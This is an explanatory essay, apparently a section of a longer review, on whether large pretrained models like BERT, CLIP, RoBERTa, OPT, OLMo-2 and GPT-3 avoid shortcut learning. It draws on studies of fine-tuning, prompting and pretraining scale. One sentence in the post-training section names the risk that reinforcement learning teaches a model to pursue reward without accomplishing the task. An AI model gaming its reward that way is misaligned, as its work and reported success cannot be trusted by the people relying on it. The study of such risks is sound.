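A sentence that begins "Unless the senators ran" doesn't entail that the senators ran, but one that begins "Because the banker ran" does entail that the banker ran. With ordinary training, BERT got 50% of the "unless" type right and 100% of the "because" type. With the augmented data, which contained neither type, it got 100% of the "unless" type right and 3% of the "because" type. Its average on the two types fell from 75% to about 52%, even though it had seen thousands of examples meant to correct the shortcut.

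The benefit was also uneven on another research group's sentences, which were comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog") that reused all the premise's words. Where the overlap rule fails, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest this is because most HANS sentences are short.

The critics' own experiment supports the view that the fine-tuning data was largely to blame. The same pretrained network behaved very differently once its training data included 15,000 more examples (about 4% of MultiNLI's size) that contradicted the shortcut. But someone had to identify the shortcut before writing those examples, and the improvement often didn't extend to similar cases.

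### The same model before and after narrow training

A more general test would measure a broadly trained model's robustness before and after it learns from a narrow dataset. OpenAI ran such a test on images in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that learned to match 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. It can classify a photograph with no further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana". Several of the researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, had also worked on the GPT-3 paper.

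The standard benchmark here is ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Models trained on it do much worse on similar photographs from other sources. One typical network made five times as many mistakes on seven such datasets as on ImageNet's own test images. Radford and colleagues cited Geirhos and colleagues' explanation for this among others, but noted that nearly all the evidence came from models trained on ImageNet, so they asked whether deep learning or ImageNet was at fault.

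To answer this, they needed a measure that doesn't simply reward accuracy, since models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on other datasets too. That measure, effective robustness, is a model's accuracy on a new dataset minus the accuracy expected of ordinary models with the same ImageNet score. For example, if models that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on a new dataset, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the new dataset has an effective robustness of six percentage points.

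With no training on ImageNet, CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other datasets. Radford and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's output using ImageNet's labelled photographs, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the field had gained in the previous three years. Average accuracy on the other seven datasets fell slightly. Accuracy dropped by 4.7 points on artistic renditions and by 3.8 on household objects photographed at odd angles, and rose clearly on only one dataset, whose makers had copied ImageNet's construction procedure.

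After this training, CLIP lost almost all of its advantage in effective robustness. The researchers also trained the classifier on smaller sets of labelled photographs, and the advantage shrank steadily as the sets grew. With sixteen photographs per category, the adapted model matched the original on ImageNet but was less robust.

This is strong evidence for the GPT-3 paper's claim about narrow data, because the network and its pretraining were the same throughout. It is less clear whether the extra 9.2 points came from shortcuts, a possibility that Radford and colleagues raised but said they could not confidently settle. Moreover, effective robustness fell mostly because ImageNet accuracy rose while accuracy elsewhere barely changed, so narrow training mainly added a skill that didn't transfer.

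"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, also acknowledged the limits of broad data. CLIP classified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly on MNIST, a very easy test on which a basic statistical model does better, and a search found almost no similar images in its training data. The paper concluded that CLIP does little about brittle generalization itself and instead relies on its training data being varied enough to cover every input, which the paper called "a naive assumption".

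### Was it the data or the training method?

CLIP differed from ImageNet models in several ways, including the amount of data, the use of captions and the use of prompts. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which of these differences made it robust.

Earlier work had ruled out the amount of data by showing that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness the same. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with category labels. The two were about equally robust, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. More than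 a hundred variations in prompt wording produced no real gain in robustness either.

The source of the images did affect robustness. The researchers took about 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr and trained a network on the images alone. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet category name, using that name as the label. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the other datasets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all 15 million images and captions. The network's effective robustness was close to CLIP's and higher than that of models trained on ImageNet.

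Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training data. Their evidence that the data's source matters is good, but they compared a few existing collections and did not vary diversity by itself. The result also counts against a simple version of the scaling reply, because more data of the same kind did not help. Their Flickr model stayed robust even though fine-tuning on labelled examples had changed its weights. Fine-tuning itself can't be the cause if a model can learn from labels drawn from a broad source without losing robustness.

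The method of fine-tuning still matters when the data is narrow. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with linear probing, which adjusts only the network's last layer (its "head") and keeps the pretrained features that feed into it. They used the same pretrained networks and the same training images for both, and tested the results on ten out-of-distribution datasets. They also tried linear probing first and full fine-tuning afterwards:

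| Method | Same source as training data | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on familiar data but scored seven points lower on unfamiliar data. The gap was sometimes much larger. With a CLIP network trained further on ImageNet, full fine-tuning scored 52.4% on artistic renditions, while linear probing scored 70.6%.

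Kumar and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the prediction is f(x) = vᵀBx. The matrix B turns an input x into features, and the head v combines the features into an answer. Each step of fine-tuning changes B only along directions that occur in the training inputs. If a direction u is at right angles to all of them, fine-tuning leaves Bu unchanged. But the head applies to every input, and it adjusts to the changed features.

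Suppose the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has found the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂, so the head only has to multiply it by 2. In the training data, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing finds the multiplier 2 and is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning starts with the head at zero and changes the head and the feature together, in very small steps, until the training error disappears. It ends with a head of about 1.25 and the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂. This fits the training data perfectly, since 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, but the model multiplies x₂ by 1.25 instead of 2. If fine-tuning starts from the head that linear probing found, there is no error to correct, so the feature stays intact.

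The model in this example goes wrong because the training data never varies x₂, even though the example contains no misleading cue. A drop in accuracy on new data therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned a shortcut. Distorted features, in turn, can't explain why CLIP lost its advantage after adaptation, because Radford and colleagues changed only the final classifier. Narrow data seems to do harm in at least two ways, by teaching the final classifier patterns that hold only in that data and by disturbing features that would have worked elsewhere.

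The theory's predictions held up fairly well in real networks. On one dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar ones by 0.0167, a difference in the predicted direction but not a large one. Starting from the probed head reduced both changes to about 0.001. Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing when the pretrained features were poor or the new data was nearly identical to the old. Kumar and colleagues expect full fine-tuning to do more harm as pretraining improves, because it will have better features to damage. This gives the concern about powerful models in the GPT-3 paper a more plausible basis than expressiveness alone.

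### Fine-tuning and prompting at equal size

All of this evidence about method comes from images. For language models, early comparisons seemed to favour prompting, but they usually compared a prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned RoBERTa Large, which has about one five-hundredth as many weights. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) removed this difference by testing both methods on the same models, seven versions of the language model OPT with between 125 million and 30 billion weights, all pretrained on the same text. Each model got sixteen labelled examples, either in its prompt or for prompt-based fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights using examples phrased as prompts. The models were tested on the part of HANS that targets the broadest overlap rule.

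The table gives the average advantage of fine-tuning over prompting on HANS, in percentage points, with models of the same size. The sixteen examples came from either RTE or MultiNLI.

| Weights | Examples from RTE | Examples from MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning was never much worse than prompting and was sometimes clearly better. Prompting improved sharply only in the largest model, which brought it level with fine-tuning. With MultiNLI examples in the prompt, even that model did well on HANS in only four of ten runs. In Pythia, a second family of models, fine-tuning was six points better than prompting at 12 billion weights.

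The result also bears on the prediction that larger models will use more shortcuts after narrow fine-tuning, since fine-tuned OPT models mostly did better on HANS as they grew, though the average fell by four or five points between 13 and 30 billion weights. When Mosbach and colleagues raised the number of training examples from 16 to 128, the larger models improved further on HANS, while the smallest improved only on data like their training examples. This counts against the idea that more training on a narrow dataset must make a large model depend more on the cues in that dataset.

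However, 128 examples is a tiny dataset, and the GPT-3 paper criticized datasets of thousands of examples or more. The absolute scores were modest too. With MultiNLI examples, the 13-billion-parameter model averaged only eleven points more on HANS than the smallest prompted model, which scored near chance. Scores could also vary widely between runs that differed only in which examples the model saw.

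The outcome also depended heavily on when training stopped. Smaller models often did well on HANS at some point during fine-tuning, but a developer who chose the stopping point by accuracy on familiar data would miss that point. Mosbach and colleagues found that fifty HANS examples were enough to pick out a good stopping point, though this only works for a shortcut that somebody has already identified.

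Results on a third task were inconclusive, because most of the models couldn't do it even on familiar data. On HANS, at least, much of the apparent advantage of prompting over fine-tuning in earlier work came from the difference in model size.

### Narrow training since 2025

The models people use today have all been through post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver, so the question about narrow data still applies. The Llama experiments in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* come closest to testing it. On the instruction-following task, the largest model's performance fell the most as the cue became more common, which the GPT-3 paper's argument predicts. But the differences were small and came from one task and one training method.

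There is less evidence about reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones, often from an automatic checker. The corresponding risk is that the model learns whatever earns the reward, whether or not that accomplishes the task. DeepSeek-R1, whose training relied heavily on reinforcement learning, was the less robust of the two DeepSeek models in the previous section. But their training differed in more than one stage, and the test measured sensitivity to irrelevant features of documents, not to a cue that the training had rewarded.

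## Does predicting broad text force general solutions?

Broad text might teach a model shortcuts, as a narrow dataset can. A model trained on the web might learn only a huge number of superficial rules, each good for some kinds of text. Gwern Branwen gave the fullest argument that such a model would learn more than this in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, first published on 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper appeared. His argument, which he calls the pretraining thesis, is that what people write depends on logic, causality, history and much else, so a model that gets good enough at predicting their writing must at some point learn about those things too.

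Branwen has revised the essay since then, mostly without marking the changes. He had expressed his doubts about the thesis by 2021, when nostalgebraist quoted them. Some of the evidence is certainly newer than the original essay, including a study of RoBERTa from October 2020 and a 2021 paper cited for the suggestion that a network may switch abruptly from memorizing sums to calculating them. The suggestion may be older than the citation.

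### From letters to reasoning

Branwen measures a model's progress by its loss in bits per character. If the model gives the correct next character a probability of p, its loss on that character is −log₂ p. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit. He describes training as a series of stages, with rough figures for each:

| Loss per character | What the model has learned |
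|---|---|
| 8 bits | Nothing, so it guesses at random |
| about 5 bits | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 bits | Which words exist, and basic punctuation |
| just under 3 bits | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| about 2 bits | Simple relations, as in "Jefferson was President after Washington" |
| 1 to 2 bits | Consistent pronouns, and how to imitate a genre |
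| about 0.7 bits | Whatever people know that helps them predict text |

The later stages require more knowledge and reduce the loss by fewer bits. One of his examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned how names relate to gender has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds 1 bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, even though any reader would notice the mistake. If a story describes someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead, the error adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

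Branwen concludes that the last bits of prediction error are the most valuable to remove. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the remaining gap between models and people at more than 0.4 bits per character. He thinks closing it would take causal reasoning, common sense and an understanding of other people's motives, because a model that has already learned the easy patterns has only the hard ones left.

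The stages are less certain than the table makes them look. Branwen quotes a 2011 paper by Collobert and colleagues, which cites a loss of 1.46 bits per character for a model that only counts sequences of characters. In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated the figure for people at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. So a model with no grasp of meaning got close to the human range, and reached a loss at which Branwen expects a model to use pronouns consistently. Losses on different texts aren't strictly comparable, but this suggests that a model can reach a low loss by memorizing a great many sequences.

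### Why a lookup table should stop working

Branwen accepts that networks begin with shortcuts. He writes that "neural nets are lazy" and will keep using shortcuts unless the training data rules them out. In his account, a large network works like an average of a vast number of smaller models. The ones that memorize examples or use superficial features are the quickest to learn and the easiest to store. If the data is too limited or training ends too soon, the network reaches a fairly low loss with these models and never learns better ones. With more data of more kinds, the superficial models keep failing, and more general ones overtake them.

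Branwen's main example is addition. He guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of memorized sums in the space an addition algorithm would need, so memorizing takes less space at first. But a lookup table grows with the range of numbers it covers. For example, a table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, and a table for every pair up to 999,999 has a trillion, while the method of adding digits and carrying stays the same size. Web text contains too many sums, stated or implied, for a network to store them all. Branwen argues that eventually the simplest model that predicts them accurately "just is arithmetic".

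Whether a model needs to learn the algorithm depends largely on how accurately it must predict text. Most of the sums people write down probably involve small or round numbers, which a modest table can cover. A model that uses the table and gets unusual sums wrong will still predict nearly all text well. The algorithm becomes the better option only if unusual sums are common enough that getting them right matters to overall accuracy.

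Branwen also cites experiments on video games with automatically generated levels. A program trained on hundreds of levels learned to solve them individually and did worse on new ones, but with thousands of levels it began to cope with new ones too. This is good evidence that variety can push a network from memorizing to a more general solution. However, all the levels of such a game follow the same rules, so a single solution can work for all of them. The web less obviously has a few underlying rules that would replace most of the superficial ones.

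Ilya Sutskever expressed the same confidence more briefly. Branwen quotes him as saying in the summer of 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things", and comparing the results to alchemy. Sutskever predicts success there but doesn't explain why it wouldn't rest on shortcuts. Branwen does offer an explanation, which makes his claim easier to test, but he didn't test for shortcuts himself or cite the critics' 2018 and 2019 language studies in his argument.

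### Branwen's own doubts

Branwen calls the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but says he never found it convincing. It reminded him of AIXI, a procedure that solves artificial intelligence in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but that doesn't show anyone could train one.

He lists several ways it might have failed. Subtle patterns such as logical reasoning might provide so little training signal amid the noise that a model would need more text than exists to learn them. The networks might be unable to represent abstractions and stop improving while they still performed poorly. Or a model might keep improving only superficially, absorbing more facts and phrases without ever learning to reason, which is close to the critics' objection.

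His answer was GPT-3's success, which settled some of these doubts by showing that prediction alone could produce a broadly useful model from existing text. It didn't settle the last one, because a model that had absorbed an enormous number of facts and surface patterns would also have been a great improvement on GPT-2. OpenAI did try GPT-3 on two tests designed to make shortcuts less useful. The model did fairly well on WinoGrande, a test of common sense whose makers had filtered out questions that word associations could answer, but poorly on ANLI. These results couldn't rule out that GPT-3 still relied heavily on surface patterns.

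### Is a rare mistake enough to matter?

As a hypothetical example, a shortcut might predict text as well as the correct rule except on one token (a word or part of a word) in 10,000, where its loss is 3 bits higher. The shortcut would then add 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0003 bits per token, to the model's average loss. If that loss is 3 bits per token, replacing the shortcut with the correct rule would reduce it by 0.01%, which nobody watching the loss during training would notice.

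The total cost looks very different. Over 100 billion tokens, the shortcut fails 10 million times and costs 30 million bits. A principle called minimum description length explains why the total might matter more than the average. It says that the best account of some data is the one that minimizes

(bits needed to describe the rule) + (bits needed to describe the data, given the rule).

By this standard, the correct rule is worth adopting if describing it takes fewer than 30 million bits more than describing the shortcut. With only 10 million tokens of text, the correct rule would save 3,000 bits, so the shortcut might well be the better choice. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this principle to argue that the feature a network favours depends on how much training data it has, and reports that the theory accurately predicted how networks behaved on new data. That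 supports Branwen's claim that the preferred rule can change as data grows, but the experiments used partly artificial datasets, which are very different from the whole web.

The principle also only identifies which rule would be best. Training has to find that rule through repeated small adjustments to the weights, each meant to reduce the loss on the current batch of text. In a batch of a million tokens, about a hundred would expose the hypothetical shortcut. Those hundred errors push the network towards the correct rule only if they share something it can already detect. Otherwise it may be easier for the network to memorize some of them as exceptions, as the large image networks in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments did with blond men.

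Rare patterns also compete with common ones. Branwen made this point himself in May 2022, writing in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that a GPT model will memorize a huge number of facts before learning to reason becomes worthwhile, because facts reduce the loss a lot, while reasoning helps predict the next token only "once in a great while, subtly". Studies of BERT-like models have found a similar order, with grammar appearing early in training, and world knowledge and reasoning appearing later and less reliably.

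Branwen's 2020 essay describes a related limit on the argument. It says that a learner can master very common problems one at a time, and that very rare ones may have so few examples that it can only memorize the answers. A general solution helps only with the problems in between, because they are similar but not identical. If this is right, broad text forces general solutions to some problems and encourages memorization of others, and researchers have to test which problems fall into which group.

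### Perfect prediction and real training

nostalgebraist separates the case for scaling into four claims. More data and computing power will keep lowering the loss. The loss could keep falling until only the true randomness in text is left. A model that reached that point would have a large fraction of all human abilities, since it could, for example, continue a textbook on advanced mathematics. Finally, each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter. He accepts the first three and disputes the last.

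To show why the last claim needs its own evidence, he supposes that most of the important abilities are "locked away in the very last tiny sliver of loss". That sliver might be too thin for researchers to distinguish from random variation in their test data. The pretraining thesis would then be true of a perfect predictor but irrelevant to any model people could build. The worry is more serious if, as Branwen says, the last bits are the deepest, because the deeper they are, the further a model can get without them.

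The same distinction applies to shortcuts. A perfect predictor can't use a shortcut that ever fails on the text it predicts. Real models always have some loss left over, and the average loss doesn't show where it comes from. One model might have dropped the imaginary shortcut above, and another might have kept it but learned enough extra facts to make up the 0.0003 bits. The two models would have the same loss but behave differently on a challenge set.

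It is also unclear how much a perfect predictor would know about anything besides text. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) describes a common argument that a model must learn mathematics because the right continuation of "5 + 4 =" is "9". This argument works well for sums that people usually get right. Branwen generalizes it by saying that there are many possible errors but only one truth, so a model predicts best by knowing the truth. But where most writers repeat a misconception, the misconception is the best prediction. nostalgebraist notes that much of a language model's task is to work out which mistakes a particular writer would make. This doesn't make perfect prediction any easier, because imitating a confused mathematician can take more skill than doing the mathematics. But it does mean that training rewards a correct answer only when the writer would have given one.

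Some evidence suggests that real models replace cruder rules with better ones as they grow. nostalgebraist reproduces a result from OpenAI in which models had to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave the right names hardly any probability. Larger ones responded to the topic of presidents but favoured George Washington both times, and only the largest got both right. This looks like a shift from loosely associating "president" with "Washington" to using the word "second". Still, the names of the first two presidents are common enough that a model could have memorized both answers.

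### How much pretraining did RoBERTa need?

*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), by Warstadt, Zhang, Samuel Bowman and others, was the most direct test of whether pretraining moves a model from surface patterns to deeper ones. Branwen now cites it as evidence that models pass gradually from superficial correlations to more human-like "linguistic biases" as data increases.

The researchers trained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They added the publicly available RoBERTa Base, whose pretraining text they estimated at 30 billion words. Then they fine-tuned all thirteen on tasks that could be solved in two ways. In one task, every positive sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while every negative sentence has neither. A model can get all the training examples right by checking the form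 of the main verb, which requires some knowledge of grammar, or by looking for "the". To find out which rule a model had learned, they tested it on sentences with only one of the two features.

They built twenty such tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, such as the sentence's length or whether it is capitalized like a title. For each task they calculated the correlation between the model's answers and the answers the linguistic rule would give. A score of 1 means the model followed the linguistic rule throughout, and −1 means it followed the surface rule throughout.

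A model can't use a feature it doesn't represent, so the researchers first checked that each model could learn each feature when nothing else predicted the label. Most could, even with little pretraining, although two of the grammatical features needed about 100 million words. But when a surface rule and a linguistic rule both fitted the training data, every model with up to 1 billion words of pretraining mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa Base followed the linguistic rule with any regularity, and it still used the surface rule much of the time.

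The researchers then replaced a few of the training examples with sentences that fit only the linguistic rule. The table shows roughly what share of such exceptions it took before the linguistic rule began to win:

| Pretraining text | Exceptions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | The switch was incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
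| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Mixed results with no exceptions at all |

On one difficult pair of features, RoBERTa Base needed only 10 exceptions in 10,000 examples, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. This supports Branwen, because nobody built a preference for grammar into RoBERTa, and more text made the preference stronger. In one case, RoBERTa Base ignored a perfect correlation between the label and the word "the" and used the form of a verb instead.

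The result also shows that models develop a preference for linguistic features slowly. The rules in these tasks are simple, and the models could detect most of the features after about a million words, but they needed over a billion to begin favouring them. BERT learned from about 3.3 billion tokens, more than the models that favoured surface rules but fewer than the one that had started to favour linguistic rules, so its failures on HANS are not surprising. Warstadt and colleagues note that NLI requires knowledge of grammar, meaning and the world at once, and they expect models to need still more data to favour features that combine all three.

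The 1-billion-word and 30-billion-word results aren't directly comparable, however, because RoBERTa Base was a single model from another research group, and its pretraining text included news and other web pages as well as the books and encyclopedia articles that the smaller models used. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the variety of its data rather than the quantity, which would support Branwen's argument even more strongly. Warstadt and colleagues also found that the models relied on some surface features much more than others. They rarely relied on sentence length but strongly favoured capitalization over grammar.

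### Having a feature and using it

One possible reason a model represents grammar but ignores it is that other features are easier to extract from its internal representations. Researchers measure how easy a feature is to extract by training a small classifier, called a probe, on those representations and counting the bits needed to describe the correct labels with its help. Fewer bits mean the feature is easier to extract. According to *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues found that models tend to generalize from the more extractable features.

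*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the same measure to a different kind of training, testing pairs of features in GPT-2, and found the bias its title describes. In one sentiment task, the spurious feature had a description length of 171 and the intended one 907, so the spurious feature was far easier to extract. In another, the figures were 897 and 159, so the intended feature was easier. On this account, whether a model takes a shortcut depends on how the two particular features compare, and a general statement that the model "understands grammar" doesn't establish whether it will.

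It also helps to explain the delay in RoBERTa. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) measured extractability in models trained on different amounts of text and found that most of the improvement came within the first 100 million words. The preference for linguistic rules took much more text to develop. If the relative ease of extracting two features decides which one a model uses, grammar can become fairly easy to extract early on while the model still uses an even easier feature, such as the presence of "the".

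This exposes a weakness in the inference from the pretraining thesis to the claim that large models avoid shortcuts. Training on text prediction pushes a model to learn general rules, but not to discard superficial ones. Letter frequencies, common phrases and word associations remain useful for prediction long after the model has learned general rules, so it will probably keep both. It can then still use the superficial features when it learns a new task from labelled examples or a prompt.

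*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) gives a different, more specific theory of how pretraining could help models like BERT, which learn by filling in blanks. Suppose one word in a sentence is a misleading cue and another part of the sentence always determines the right label. During pretraining, the model sometimes has to predict the misleading word from its context. It learns how likely the word is in that context, which lets it rely less on the word later. This could happen without any of the deep understanding that Branwen has in mind. However, the result is theoretical and relies on simplified assumptions, and GPT-3 learned by predicting the next token, not by filling in blanks.

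### After trillions of tokens

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that OLMo-2, a family of open models, still chose surface rules after training on 3 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times as much text as RoBERTa Base. If the trend in RoBERTa had continued, models with that much pretraining would hardly ever have done so.

Researchers looked at whether models associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a subject area. For instance, a model might learn that questions patterned like "Where is Paris located?" should be answered with a country. It could then answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense.

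For a controlled test, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 on 21,606 sentences about pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of relation had its own grammatical pattern. They then tested the models on the usual pattern, on the pattern from a different subject area, and on the usual pattern with key words replaced by their opposites. These are the results for the versions of OLMo-2 that had already learned to follow instructions:

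| Weights | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area | Usual pattern, opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% |

The models did almost as well when the words meant the opposite, but far worse when the pattern changed. Model size made no consistent difference, except on paraphrases within the same subject area, where accuracy rose from 53% in the smallest model to 84% in the largest.

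The experiment's vague wording made the task harder for the models. To avoid giving hints, the researchers wrote every sentence as a vague statement that one thing is associated with another. A typical sentence said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country. This wording barely indicates which relation is meant, so the grammatical pattern was one of the few clues the models had. Using it was reasonable during training, but when the pattern was unfamiliar, little in the sentence showed that the answer should be a country.

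Shaib and colleagues also tested for the effect in FlanV2, a real collection of instructions used in OLMo-2's later training. On a task that uses SNLI's sentences, the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy with reworded instructions was 61% for familiar combinations of template and content and 46% for unfamiliar ones. But they classed a combination as familiar if the model had got it right with the original wording, and unfamiliar otherwise, so some of the gap would appear even in a model with no grammatical shortcut. They found similar drops in GPT-4o, but describe these as speculative because they don't know whether it was trained on the same data.

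In both experiments, the suspected source of the shortcut was fine-tuning or instruction data, so neither refutes the claim that pretraining itself favours general rules. They do count against the stronger hope that a model with enough pretraining will apply those rules to whatever it learns next.

### Do models memorize sums or learn to add?

Arithmetic allows a test of pretraining itself, because an algorithm for addition works as well on rare numbers as on common ones and a lookup table doesn't. In 2022 Razeghi and colleagues tested models with up to about 6 billion weights and counted how often each number occurred in their pretraining text, which was public. The models were much more accurate at arithmetic with common numbers than with rare ones. Partial memorization would produce this gap, but the models might also have learned a rough procedure and represented rare numbers too poorly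 to apply it. In either case, pretraining had not forced them to learn the fully general solution. The models were far smaller than GPT-3, so the result doesn't show whether larger ones would have the same gap.

Scale also weakens one of the constraints Branwen relies on. In his account, a memorizing model eventually becomes too large to compete with a calculating one, but larger networks also have more room for memorized text. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) found that larger language models memorized their training data faster in every setting tested. They could also memorize more of it before starting to overfit, and they tended to forget less. A bigger model trained on the same text therefore has less need to find a compact rule, and only more data, or more varied data, can restore that need. This is consistent with the pretraining thesis,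 which calls for data to grow along with the model, but it means that increasing model size alone can't force general solutions.

The best evidence that a network can go from memorizing to calculating comes from grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on part of a table of results for an arithmetic operation. The networks soon memorized the entries they had seen but did badly on the rest. After much more training on the same data, they fairly suddenly began to get the missing entries right too. This resembles the abrupt change that Branwen's essay suggests for arithmetic.

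The conditions were very different from those of a language model, though. Each network had one task and a small table with no errors in it, and was trained on the same examples many times. According to Branwen's essay, GPT-3 processed about half of its training text once, and the arithmetic in that text is scattered among everything else. Grokking shows that a network can switch from memorization to a general rule, but it gives little indication of how often this happens when a model is trained on web text.

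In 2022, Branwen predicted that the largest vision models would become robust to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a network, without any special methods. In a note added in 2025, he called this "not yet proven". By 2024, he was also looking for ways to make networks reach general solutions more often. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, his proposal timestamped April 2024, suggests that human brains may learn differently from language models. It recommends training very large networks with unusually big adjustments to the weights, to trigger grokking and reach a solution that generalizes widely. He expects such a network to perform poorly until near the end of training and to memorize little of its data, whereas ordinary language models improve steadily from the start and memorize a great deal.

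## Does prompting avoid dataset artifacts?

The crowd workers who wrote contradictions for SNLI often used "nobody" or "never", so a model fine-tuned on their sentences can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever one of those words appears. A model that has never seen those sentences can't have learned the habit from them. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so according to this reply, a prompted model can't pick up artifacts from a test's training data.

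In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues list "avoidance of spurious correlations" as an advantage of zero-shot prompting, where the model gets only an instruction. They make an exception for correlations that "occur very broadly" in the pretraining text. For few-shot prompting, they claim only that a model is less likely to learn an overly narrow distribution. They cite no evidence that prompting does better, and they report no result on HANS.

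Their exception could be a large one. People who reuse most of the words from their last sentence are often restating it, so high word overlap may go with agreement across the web. A model could then follow something like the overlap rule without having seen any NLI examples. It is also hard to be sure that a model trained on the web has never seen a particular dataset. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for their test examples and found a few datasets where contamination might have inflated the scores.

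Few-shot prompting can expose a model to a dataset's artifacts when the examples in the prompt come from that dataset. For SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, Brown and colleagues drew 32 examples at random from each task's training set. If an artifact appears in 30% of a training set, about ten of the 32 examples will contain it, and a model that can pick up a task from 32 examples may be able to pick up the artifact too.

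GPT-3's near-chance scores on ANLI can't settle the matter, because a model that is mostly guessing hasn't shown that it avoids artifacts.

### Cues inside the prompt

GPT-3's answers depended heavily on features of the prompt unrelated to the task. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four short texts labelled positive or negative, then asked it to label new ones. Reordering the same four examples could move its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

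Much of this came from a tendency to repeat recent answers. After three positive examples and a final negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the texts negative. It also favoured the label that appeared most often in the prompt, and labels that are common words on the web. When sorting texts into fourteen equally common topics, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". The preference for common words is a small example of the exception in the GPT-3 paper, since it comes from pretraining and applies to any dataset.

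These biases mostly shift all the answers in one direction, so Zhao and colleagues could correct for them. They replaced the text with "N/A", which should get 50% for each label, but with one prompt GPT-3 rated it 61.8% positive. They then divided each label's probability by its value for "N/A". A text that GPT-3 rates 60% positive gets 0.60 ÷ 0.618, or 0.97, for positive and 0.40 ÷ 0.382, or 1.05, for negative, so the answer changes to negative. Corrections like this raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. They can't remove a shortcut like the word-overlap rule, which affects only some inputs.

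A few examples can also teach a prompted model a shortcut. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, showed this with WinoBias, a test in which the model must decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. In half of the items the right answer fits a stereotype about men's and women's jobs, and in the other half it contradicts one. The researchers put sixteen solved items in the prompt and varied how many of them fitted the stereotype. The table gives accuracy on the harder type of item, where grammar alone doesn't settle the answer:

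| Examples in the prompt | Stereotype is right | Stereotype is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89.2% | 81.1% |
| All fit the stereotype | 93.4% | 42.4% |
| All contradict the stereotype | 50.8% | 80.8% |

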